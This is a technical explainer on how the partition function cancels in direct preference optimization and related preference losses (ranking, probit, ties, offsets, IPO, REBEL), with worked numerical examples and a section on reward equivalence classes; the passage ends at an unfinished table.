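# How the partition function cancels in direct preference optimization, and when it does not

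## Background: preference data, the penalized objective and its normalizer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on human judgments of which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a replacement for a longer procedure, in which developers first train a separate model to score responses and then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable. DPO has the same goal but uses a single loss function and ordinary supervised training. This works because the score of a response equals a quantity computed from the language model's own probabilities, plus the logarithm of a sum over every possible response to the prompt. That sum, known as the partition function or normalizer, has too many terms to compute, but it is the same for all responses to one prompt,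 so it cancels when two of them are compared.

A prompt x is the whole input the model conditions on, including any system text, earlier conversation turns and images. A response y is the complete text the model returns. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position they assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens gives π(y|x), the probability of the whole response given the prompt. π is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. π(y|x) is easy to compute for any given response, but formulas that involve all possible responses are hard to compute.

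### Preference pairs and the two-stage method

Preference data consist of comparisons in which a labeler reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better response. Each comparison gives a triple (x, y_w, y_l) of prompt, preferred response and rejected response. Comparisons suit human judges better than numerical scores do. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people found it hard to make consistent fine distinctions when giving absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests.

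OpenAI trained its 2022 InstructGPT models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that DPO replaced. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. The team hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good responses, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on those demonstrations. Next, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The team used these pairs to train a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x,y). Finally, the fine-tuned language model, called the policy, generated responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy toward higher scores.

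The procedure works well, but it requires several large networks and fresh text from the policy throughout training. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes DPO as combining the reward-model and reinforcement learning stages into one loss. Lambert says that developers now run many rounds of feedback and optimization, in which DPO is one of several interchangeable optimizers.

Turning comparisons into a reward takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a reward and sets the probability that y₁ beats y₂ at

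P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. The difference in reward is therefore the logarithm of the odds. Take a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 0, ln 2 (about 0.693) and ln 4 (about 1.386). Then C beats A with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. B beats A with probability 2/3, and C beats B with the same probability. The odds multiply along the chain, 2 to 1 and 2 to 1 making 4 to 1, and real labelers need not be so orderly. The model does leave room for disagreement, which is just as well, since the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

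To fit the reward model, developers minimize the logistic loss

−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)),

averaged over the data. If a labeler prefers C to A, the rewards above give a loss of −ln 0.8, or 0.223; if the labeler prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.609. Only the difference between two rewards enters, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the level by hand after training, with a shift that gave the contractors' demonstrations an average score of zero.

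### The penalized objective

The reinforcement learning stage does not maximize reward alone. It also charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model from which training starts. The size of the move is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

In words, it is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times more probable π makes the response than π_ref does. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The objective is then to choose the policy that maximizes

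expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

averaged over prompts, with β > 0 setting the strength of the penalty. The objective has lasted: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives it in this form.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to hold the policy near text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged only style and the reference model had to supply the coherence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that the penalty would be needed even with a perfect reward. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, so the model can produce only one answer to each prompt and loses most of what it learned about language.

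### The optimal policy

The penalized objective has an exact solution. If the policy may take any form, the maximization splits into a separate problem for each prompt, and for one prompt the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) { r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] }.

Take out a factor of −β and write r(x,y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(x,y)/β). The two logarithms merge into one:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log{ π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] }.

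The sum would be a KL divergence if the expression in square brackets were a probability distribution over responses. In general it is not, because its values do not add up to 1. They add up to the normalizer,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

Dividing by Z(x) repairs this and gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The expression in square brackets is therefore Z(x) π*(y|x). Since Z(x) is the same for every y, and the probabilities π(y|x) sum to 1, its logarithm comes out of the sum as a constant:

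J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on π. Gibbs' inequality states that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It follows from log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. If we set t = π*(y|x)/π(y|x) and average over responses drawn from π, the right-hand side is at most zero. So the objective is largest when π = π*, which makes π* the optimal policy.

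The remaining constant is the soft value, V(x) = β log Z(x), which expresses the normalizer in units of reward. It is the highest value of the objective that any policy can reach on prompt x. Z(x) and V(x) depend on the prompt, the reference policy, the reward function and β, but not on any particular response or the policy being trained.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(x,y)/β) is the evidence for each response, and Z(x) is the average of that evidence under the prior. So a response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability however high its reward. They also noted that the network may be unable to represent π* exactly, in which case training can only approach it.

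For the three responses above, let the reference probabilities be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and set β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.263 |
| B | 0.3 | ln 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.316 |
| C | 0.2 | ln 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.421 |
| Sum | 1 | | | Z = 1.9 | 1 |

The products sum to Z = 1.9, and dividing each by 1.9 gives the last column. C becomes more likely than A, but A keeps about a quarter of the probability. The soft value is V = ln 1.9, about 0.642. The optimal policy achieves this value, with an expected reward of 0.803 minus a penalty of 0.161. Other policies score lower. The reference policy has no penalty, but its expected reward is only 0.485. Always answering C gives the highest reward, 1.386, but the penalty is ln 5, about 1.609, which leaves −0.223.

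A smaller β lets the optimal policy move further from the reference policy. At β = 0.5, the normalizer rises to 4.9 and the optimal probabilities become 0.102, 0.245 and 0.653. At β = 2, the probabilities are 0.378, 0.320 and 0.302, so A is still the most probable response. The value V(x) is called soft because it shifts gradually from near the highest reward when β is very small to near the reference policy's average reward when β is very large.

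The formula is older than DPO. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, used one of the same general shape to control robot arms. Their algorithm multiplies the old policy's probability of each sampled action by a positive transformation of its reward, then divides by the total. It is only a forerunner, because their objective had no KL penalty and the total ran over sampled actions. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, obtained the exponential form, with a partition function for each state of the environment, by maximizing expected improvement under a limit on the KL divergence. In the same year, Ziegler and colleagues stated the optimal policy for a language model without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for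 Fine-Tuning Language Models*, proved the result using the KL divergence to π* and traced the penalized objective to earlier work on control. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the argument to whole trajectories of an agent.

### Why the sum is out of reach

Z(x) takes one line of arithmetic when there are three responses, but for a language model the sum runs over every text the model could return. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the continuations in their style tasks were 24 tokens long. Each prompt had 50,257²⁴ possible responses, or about 7 × 10¹¹². For summaries of 75 tokens, the longest they allowed, the count is about 4 × 10³⁵². A computer scoring 10¹⁸ responses every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. These are short texts, and each further token multiplies the count by 50,257.

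We can't safely approximate Z(x) by summing over only the responses that are probable under the reference model. With β = 0.1, the default in the DPO experiments, raising a response's reward by 1 multiplies its weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a response that the reference model almost never produces may account for much of Z(x). Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them, but this was impractical at larger KL divergences.

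This was a serious obstacle to fitting a language model to π* directly. Doing so requires either samples from π*, which no one has, or the value of π*(y|x) for given responses. Computing that value requires Z(x) for every prompt in the data, and Z(x) must be recomputed whenever the reward model changes. Peng and colleagues fitted their policy by weighted regression and left the factor 1/Z out of the weights. This omission changes how much each state counts in training, but not which policy is best in any single state.

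Reinforcement learning avoids computing Z(x) in another way. Because J(π) = V(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), any change to π that raises the objective also brings π closer to π*, and V(x) contributes nothing to the gradient. PPO can therefore work from sampled responses, their rewards and their probabilities under the trained and reference policies. However, it has to keep sampling responses during training, which makes RLHF computationally demanding.

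Rafailov and colleagues also noted that estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation, which makes the formula for π* hard to use. They rearranged the formula to give the reward in terms of the policy, then substituted that reward into the Bradley–Terry model. The model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels.

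## How the normalizer cancels in pairs and rankings

### Writing the reward in terms of the policy

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(x,y)/β) and divides by Z(x). Taking logarithms turns these products into sums:

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x).

Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term is the log-ratio reward, or implicit reward, written r̂(x,y) below. It is positive if the response is more probable under π* than under π_ref, and negative if it is less probable. The second term is the soft value V(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt. The formula holds for any response with nonzero probability under π_ref.

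With the three responses from before, β = 1 and V = ln 1.9 = 0.642:

| Response | Optimal probability | Reference probability | Ratio | Log-ratio reward | Log-ratio reward + V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.263 | 0.5 | 0.526 | −0.642 | 0 |
| B | 0.316 | 0.3 | 1.053 | 0.051 | 0.693 |
| C | 0.421 | 0.2 | 2.105 | 0.744 | 1.386 |

Each log-ratio reward is 0.642 below the original reward. The two policies are enough to compute the gap between the rewards of C and A, which is 0.744 − (−0.642) = 1.386, but recovering C's original reward of 1.386 also requires Z.

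### Pairs and the DPO loss

The Bradley–Terry model uses only such gaps. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, replacing each reward in its formula with r̂ + β log Z(x) gives P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) as

exp(r̂(x,y₁) + β log Z(x)) / [exp(r̂(x,y₁) + β log Z(x)) + exp(r̂(x,y₂) + β log Z(x))].

Since exp(β log Z(x)) = Z(x)^β, the same factor multiplies all three exponentials, a step that Lambert writes out in full:

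Z(x)^β exp(r̂(x,y₁)) / [Z(x)^β exp(r̂(x,y₁)) + Z(x)^β exp(r̂(x,y₂))].

Dividing the numerator and denominator by Z(x)^β leaves

exp(r̂(x,y₁)) / [exp(r̂(x,y₁)) + exp(r̂(x,y₂))] = σ(r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂)).

In the example, the original rewards give C a probability of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 of beating A. The log-ratio rewards give 2.105/(2.105 + 0.526), which is also 0.8. Both exponentials are divided by 1.9, so their ratio stays the same.

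The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, with the policy under training, π_θ, in place of π*. The subscript θ stands for the network's weights. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

averaged over the data. Computing it takes four numbers per comparison: the log-probability of each response under each of the two models. Lambert's code for the loss is four lines long.

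Rafailov and colleagues describe the substitution as a change of variables. Each reward r has an optimal policy, π_r. The DPO loss at π_r equals the reward-model loss at r because the two losses assign the same probability to every comparison. Every policy with the same possible responses as π_ref is also optimal for some reward, namely its own log-ratio reward. Developers can therefore search over policies instead of rewards. No policy can have a lower DPO loss than the best reward's optimal policy, because that policy's log-ratio reward would then have a lower reward-model loss than the best reward.

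At the start of training, π_θ usually equals π_ref, so both log-ratio rewards are zero and every comparison has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. At the optimal policy in the example, a comparison with C preferred to A has a loss of 0.223, the same as under the original rewards.

Z(x) is absent from the gradient as well. For one comparison, the gradient with respect to the weights is

−β σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) × [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)].

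The bracket pushes the two log-probabilities apart. The logistic factor in front is the probability that the current policy implies for the opposite label, so surprising labels have more influence. This factor is 0.5 at the start. At the optimal policy, it is 0.2 for a label preferring C to A and 0.8 for a label preferring A to C. If labelers choose C 80% of the time, the average update from this pair is then zero, because 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the language model to degenerate.

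### Rankings

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of K responses. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best response from all K with probability proportional to exp(reward), then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of the ranking y₁, y₂, …, y_K, from best to worst, is

∏ₖ exp(r(x,yₖ)) / [exp(r(x,yₖ)) + exp(r(x,yₖ₊₁)) + … + exp(r(x,y_K))],

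where the product runs over k = 1 to K. With K = 2, the first factor is the Bradley–Terry formula and the second equals 1.

Substituting the log-ratio form gives, at stage k,

Z(x)^β exp(r̂(x,yₖ)) / { Z(x)^β [exp(r̂(x,yₖ)) + … + exp(r̂(x,y_K))] }.

The normalizer cancels separately at every stage. The sum left in the denominator covers only the responses the labeler has not yet ranked, so it has at most K terms. The ranking loss is the negative logarithm of the whole product, with π_θ in place of π*.

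For the ranking C, B, A, the first stage has probability 4/(4 + 2 + 1) = 4/7 and the second has probability 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3, so the ranking has probability 8/21, or 0.381. With log-ratio rewards, the stage probabilities are 2.105/3.684 and 1.053/1.579, which equal the same fractions. The ranking C, A, B has probability 0.190, and the ranking B, C, A has probability 0.229. Together with C, B, A, these are the only rankings that put C above A, and the three probabilities add up to 0.8, the Bradley–Terry probability that C is preferred to A.

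A developer could also split the ranking into three pairs, as OpenAI did when it trained the InstructGPT reward model. The product of the pairwise probabilities is then 0.8 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.356, and the loss is 1.034 instead of 0.965. Z(x) cancels in both losses. They differ because the pairwise version treats the comparisons as independent, though they come from a single ranking.

### The constant-shift rule

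A general rule covers both cases. Take one prompt and K responses with rewards r₁, …, r_K, and let L be a loss computed from those rewards. Suppose that adding one constant to all the rewards never changes the loss:

L(r₁ + c, …, r_K + c) = L(r₁, …, r_K) for every number c.

Z(x) drops out of any loss L that stays the same when a constant c is added to all K rewards for a prompt x. Each reward is rₖ = r̂ₖ + V(x), where r̂ₖ is the log-ratio reward and V(x) = β log Z(x). Adding c = −V(x) to every reward leaves L(r̂₁, …, r̂_K), so the log-ratio rewards give the same loss as the original rewards.

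The condition is also necessary. Suppose adding some c to the rewards changes the loss. Adding the same c to the reward of every possible response multiplies both Z(x) and each product π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) by exp(c/β), so the optimal policy and the log-ratio rewards do not change. The loss therefore has two different values for the same policy, and no formula containing only π* and π_ref can give both. A loss that fails the test needs V(x) or some other information about the level of the rewards.

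Many preference models are random-utility models, in which each response has a utility equal to its reward plus random noise, and the labeler picks the response with the highest utility. If the noise does not depend on the reward level, adding a constant to every reward cannot change which utility is highest, so the constant cancels. The noise distribution determines the preference model, as *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) describes. Gumbel noise, which has a longer tail on the high side, yields Bradley–Terry, while normal noise yields the probit model, which dates from Thurstone's work in 1927. With Gumbel noise and more than two responses, the result is Plackett–Luce, as *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) explains.

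The rule covers only added constants. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) applies a stricter test to 33 training methods, checking whether each reduces to a difference of scores, a weight that depends only on the prompt, and an increasing function. Of these, 25 do. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, does not, because it subtracts the mean reward of a batch of responses and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so the effective weight of a pair depends on the other responses in the batch. But GRPO's adjusted rewards do pass the constant-shift test, because subtracting the mean removes any shared constant and the constant does not affect the standard deviation.

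### Probit comparisons, ties and offsets

The probit model replaces σ with Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the noise in the utility difference has variance 1, then P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = Φ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)). V(x) cancels in the subtraction, and the loss becomes −log Φ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l)). C beats A with probability 0.917 instead of 0.8.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) derives the gradient of this loss. The bracket and the factor β are the same as in DPO, but φ(m)/Φ(m) replaces σ(−m), where m is the log-ratio reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and φ is the normal density. If C's reward exceeds A's by 1.386, a label preferring C has a weight of 0.17 and a label preferring A has a weight of 1.84, compared with 0.2 and 0.8 in DPO. DPO's weight never exceeds 1, whereas the probit weight keeps growing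 as a label becomes more surprising.

In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a broader result from axioms about human choice that allow people to decline to choose. Under these axioms, the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ must have the form F(u(x,y₁) − u(x,y₂)), with F increasing. If every response has positive probability, u is the reward. They check that the normalizing term cancels in this difference. Their main theorem also shows that a developer can use any increasing function as the final loss with any choice model of this form, if the developer adjusts an intermediate component. Using a logistic loss therefore does not by itself commit a developer to Bradley–Terry.

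Ties require a third outcome. Bradley–Terry has no room for them, and developers often discard pairs that labelers find similar. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) use two older models instead. Let λ = exp(r) be the strength of a response. The model of Rao and Kupper, from 1967, sets

P(y₁ beats y₂) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + νλ₂),

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λ₁λ₂ / [(λ₁ + νλ₂)(λ₂ + νλ₁)],

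with ν ≥ 1. Davidson's model, from 1970, sets

P(y₁ beats y₂) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + 2ν√(λ₁λ₂)),

P(tie) = 2ν√(λ₁λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + 2ν√(λ₁λ₂)),

with ν ≥ 0. In both models, a larger ν makes ties more common. Adding V(x) to each reward multiplies each strength by Z(x)^β. In Rao and Kupper's tie formula, the numerator and denominator both gain the factor Z(x)^(2β). In the other three formulas, they both gain Z(x)^β, because the square root of a product of two strengths contains the factor once. All four probabilities stay the same.

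Chen and colleagues chose ν = 3 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson, so that equally good responses tie half the time. For C against A, the models give:

| Model | C wins | A wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.800 | 0.200 | none |
| Probit | 0.917 | 0.083 | none |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 0.571 | 0.077 | 0.352 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.444 |

The original and log-ratio rewards give the same value in every cell. Davidson's model preserves the odds of 4 to 1 between a win for C and a win for A, while Rao–Kupper raises them to about 7.4 to 1. Rao and Kupper reasoned that judges cannot perceive small differences, so a response must lead by some threshold before a judge picks it. With α = ln ν, their win probability is σ(r₁ − r₂ − α), which is Bradley–Terry with a shifted margin. *TODO* (2024), which also learns from ties, follows Rao and Kupper in treating preference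 as a function of the difference in log strength.

Chen and colleagues tested the tie models on translation and summarization. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a language model and scored them with an automatic metric. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation marked as the winner, reduced performance. Adding them to the tie models did not. Tied pairs also kept the trained policy closer to the reference, even in ordinary DPO. This fits the theory, because if each response should win half the time, the ideal difference in log-ratio rewards is zero, and the ratio of the two probabilities should stay the same as under π_ref.

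Offsets shift the margin by an amount that can vary from pair to pair. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) propose the loss

−log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) − Δ),

where Δ is larger when the preferred response is much better. They set Δ to a constant times an increasing function of the difference between the two responses' quality scores. These scores come from human ratings or an automatic classifier. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves Δ unchanged, as adding a constant to all the rewards leaves the rest of the margin unchanged, so the loss passes the test. With Δ = 1, a label preferring C to A has a loss of 0.519 at the earlier optimal policy, up from 0.223, and training pushes the pair further apart. When Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews, they looked for the runs with the best trade-offs between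 reward and KL divergence. The offset method accounted for all of these runs with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and for 66% of them with 7,500.

A constant positive offset gives the same win term as Rao–Kupper and makes the two win probabilities add up to less than 1. In Rao–Kupper, the remainder is the probability of a tie. Zhou and colleagues interpret it as the probability that a person declines to choose.

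### Squared losses on reward differences

Some methods fit the policy by regression, and here the constant-shift test separates two losses that look much alike. In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) assume that a reward function is already available and ask for a policy that matches it. Their first candidate is a squared error on a single response:

[ r(x,y) − r̂(x,y) − β log Z(x) ]².

This loss fails the test. Without the last term, response C would have an error of (1.386 − 0.744)² = 0.412 at the optimal policy, where the error should be zero. Training on that version would push the policy away from the optimum. Gao and colleagues use two responses to the same prompt instead and regress the difference:

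[ (r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) − (r̂(x,y) − r̂(x,y′)) ]².

For C and A, both differences are 1.386 at the optimal policy, and the error is zero.

If the fit is perfect for every pair of responses, r̂(x,y) − r(x,y) is the same number for every response to the prompt. Since the policy's probabilities sum to 1, that number must be −V(x). The policy is therefore optimal, although nobody has computed Z(x). REBEL repeats the regression over many rounds, using the policy from the previous round as π_ref. In tests on language and image generation, it performed similarly to or better than PPO and DPO.

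*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses a squared loss without a reward model. In place of a Bradley–Terry reward, IPO uses a response's win rate g(y), the probability that labelers prefer it to a response drawn at random from the distribution that supplied the data. The optimal policy is again π_ref(y|x) exp(g(y)/β) divided by a normalizer. The normalizer cancels in the ratio of two responses' probabilities, so the difference in their log-ratio rewards should equal g(y) − g(y′).

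Labelers give verdicts rather than win rates, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that verdicts are enough. Each labeled pair enters the loss twice, once in each order. The target difference is 1 when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does. Let m = r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l). The two terms are (m − 1)² and m², and their sum equals 2(m − 1/2)² plus a constant. The IPO loss is therefore, up to constants,

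[ r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) − 1/2 ]².

In the example, suppose the responses in the data come from the reference policy and labelers follow Bradley–Terry. The win rates of A, B and C are then 0.39, 0.55 and 0.70. With β = 1, IPO's normalizer is 1.661, compared with 1.9 for DPO, and its optimal probabilities are 0.445, 0.313 and 0.242. C and A differ by 0.31 in log-ratio reward, compared with 1.386 under DPO, so IPO stays much closer to the reference policy. IPO's normalizer cancels for the same reason as DPO's.

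Zhou and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover losses like this one, which rise again once the margin passes its target. The constant-shift rule still applies because it holds for a loss of any shape.

### What the compared responses must share

If the prompt, the reference policy, β or the reward function differs between two responses, the reward gap is

r₁ − r₂ = r̂₁ − r̂₂ + (V₁ − V₂),

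and the last term need not be zero. Three conditions therefore matter when calculating the log-ratio rewards:

- **The full prompt.** Both responses need the same system text, conversation history and images. If the training code cuts the history short for one response, the two responses have different normalizers. The same problem arises when a comparison deliberately pairs responses to different prompts.
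- **The reference policy.** Both ratios need the same π_ref in the denominator. In REBEL, where the reference changes every round, both responses in a pair must use the same round's reference.
- **The penalty strength β.** Suppose that C's log-ratio reward comes from the optimal policy at β = 1 and A's comes from the optimal policy at β = 0.5. The soft values are 0.642 and 0.795, so the log-ratio rewards are 0.744 and −0.795. Their difference is 1.539 rather than 1.386, and C's probability of beating A comes out as 0.823 instead of 0.8.

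The two responses do not have to come from the same model. REBEL draws one from the current policy and may take the other from a fixed dataset. Rafailov and colleagues trained their summarization model on preferences between summaries that a different model had written. The source of a response affects which comparisons appear in the data, but V(x) does not depend on it.

V(x) also cancels when labelers' noise varies. In the probit model in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, each response can have its own noise variance, but the mean utility difference is still r₁ − r₂, so V(x) cancels. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) considers noise that varies by prompt. The preference probability is σ((r₁ − r₂)/q(x)), where a larger q(x) means less consistent labels, and V(x) cancels in the subtraction, before the division by q(x).

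In this model, however, comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling both q(x) and every reward leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. Unlike a constant shift, a change of scale affects the optimal policy. In the example at β = 1, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β and raises C's optimal probability from 0.421 to 0.653. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* expresses the β in the DPO loss as the strength of the KL penalty divided by the scale of the labelers' noise. This β equals the strength of the KL penalty only if the noise scale is 1, as standard Bradley–Terry assumes.

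### What depends on the preference model

The equation r = r̂ + V(x) holds for any reward function and its optimal policy, so Z(x) cancels exactly in the Bradley–Terry formula, even if labelers do not choose as the formula predicts. A developer who interprets the fitted policy as the best policy for what labelers want is assuming that they do choose this way.

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by assuming that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that part of the result holds without this assumption. Whatever the preferences are, if some reward function fits them best under the Bradley–Terry loss, then the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is optimal under the penalized objective for that reward. The policy is optimal for a reward that actually governs labelers' choices only if such a reward exists and the Bradley–Terry model describes those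 choices correctly.

Suppose labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time, and the three pairs appear equally often in the data. Under Bradley–Terry, each preference requires a reward gap of ln 2, but the gaps around the cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses equal rewards, so DPO returns the reference policy and predicts an even split for every pair. Z(x) cancels in every term of the loss even though the fitted model matches none of the three preferences.

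Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues built a less symmetrical case with four responses. The first beats each of the others 75% of the time. The second beats one of the others 99% of the time and loses to the other two 75% of the time. With a weak penalty, IPO favored the first response, while DPO favored the second. The Bradley–Terry model turns a 99% win rate into a reward gap large enough to outweigh the two losses.

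There may also be no best-fitting reward. If every label for a pair prefers C to A, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the fitted gap grows without limit. The DPO policy then pushes A's probability toward zero for any β. Unanimous labels can easily occur by chance in small datasets. If C's true probability of beating A is 0.8, five labels will all favor C about a third of the time. In a simulation with three responses and one label per pair, all consistent with a single ranking, DPO learned to always give the top response, however strong the penalty. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the two-stage method is less vulnerable in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its reward gaps finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

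## Why every class of equivalent rewards has a log-ratio form

DPO searches only among log-ratio rewards, and most reward functions are not the log-ratio reward of any policy. The rewards 0, ln 2 and ln 4 in the running example are not, because a policy can raise the probability of some responses only by lowering that of others, so a log-ratio reward that is positive for one response must be negative for another. But Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function has a log-ratio counterpart that predicts the same comparisons and has the same optimal policy. Their proof assumes the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, and a neural network cannot represent all of them. Papers from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how much this matters.

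### Equivalent rewards

Two reward functions r and r′ are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x) for some function f.

Every reward function is equivalent to itself, with f = 0. If r′ is equivalent to r, then r is equivalent to r′, with −f in place of f. If r″ is also equivalent to r′, then r″ is equivalent to r, with the sum of the two functions of the prompt in place of f. The relation therefore sorts all reward functions into separate groups, called reward equivalence classes. The difference between two members of a class can vary by prompt, for example 5 on one prompt and −40 on another.

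Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities. This is the constant-shift rule with c = f(x), since the factor exp(f(x)) cancels at every stage of the Plackett–Luce model, just as Z(x)^β does. Rafailov and colleagues state this as Lemma 1 and call it a well-known problem of ranking models, citing Plackett's 1975 article on permutations. Statisticians call it an identification problem because even unlimited rankings cannot determine the level of the rewards, so anyone estimating them has to fix the level by convention. Conversely, two rewards that give the same Bradley–Terry probability for every comparison can differ only by a function of the prompt, because the log-odds of each comparison equal a reward difference.

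Equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy (Lemma 2). In the formula for π*, the shift multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β), which cancels. A second proof uses the penalized objective. Since a policy's probabilities sum to 1, adding f(x) to every reward raises the expected reward on prompt x by f(x) for every policy, so the best policy does not change. This proof does not use the formula for π*, so it also holds when the network can represent only some policies.

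### The log-ratio member of each class

To find the log-ratio member of a class, take any reward function r in it and subtract the soft value:

r̂(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log Z(x).

The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so r̂ belongs to the same class as r. r̂ is also the log-ratio reward of π_r, the optimal policy for r. This proves Theorem 1 of the DPO paper.

Each class has only one such member. Suppose that the log-ratio rewards of two policies, π and π′, differ by f(x). Then

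π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β).

Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. So f(x) = 0, and the two rewards are identical. Rafailov and colleagues call this Proposition 1.

The log-ratio reward is the one member of the class whose normalizer Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) equals 1 on every prompt. For a log-ratio reward r̂, each product π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β) equals π(y|x), and these probabilities sum to 1. Conversely, if a reward's normalizer is 1, the products already form a probability distribution, and the reward is the log-ratio reward of that distribution. DPO therefore fixes the undetermined offset of the rewards on each prompt by requiring Z(x) = 1.

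The running example has one prompt, so its class consists of the rewards 0, ln 2 and ln 4 with any constant added to all three. Four members are shown here, for β = 1:

| Member of the class | A | B | C | Its normalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
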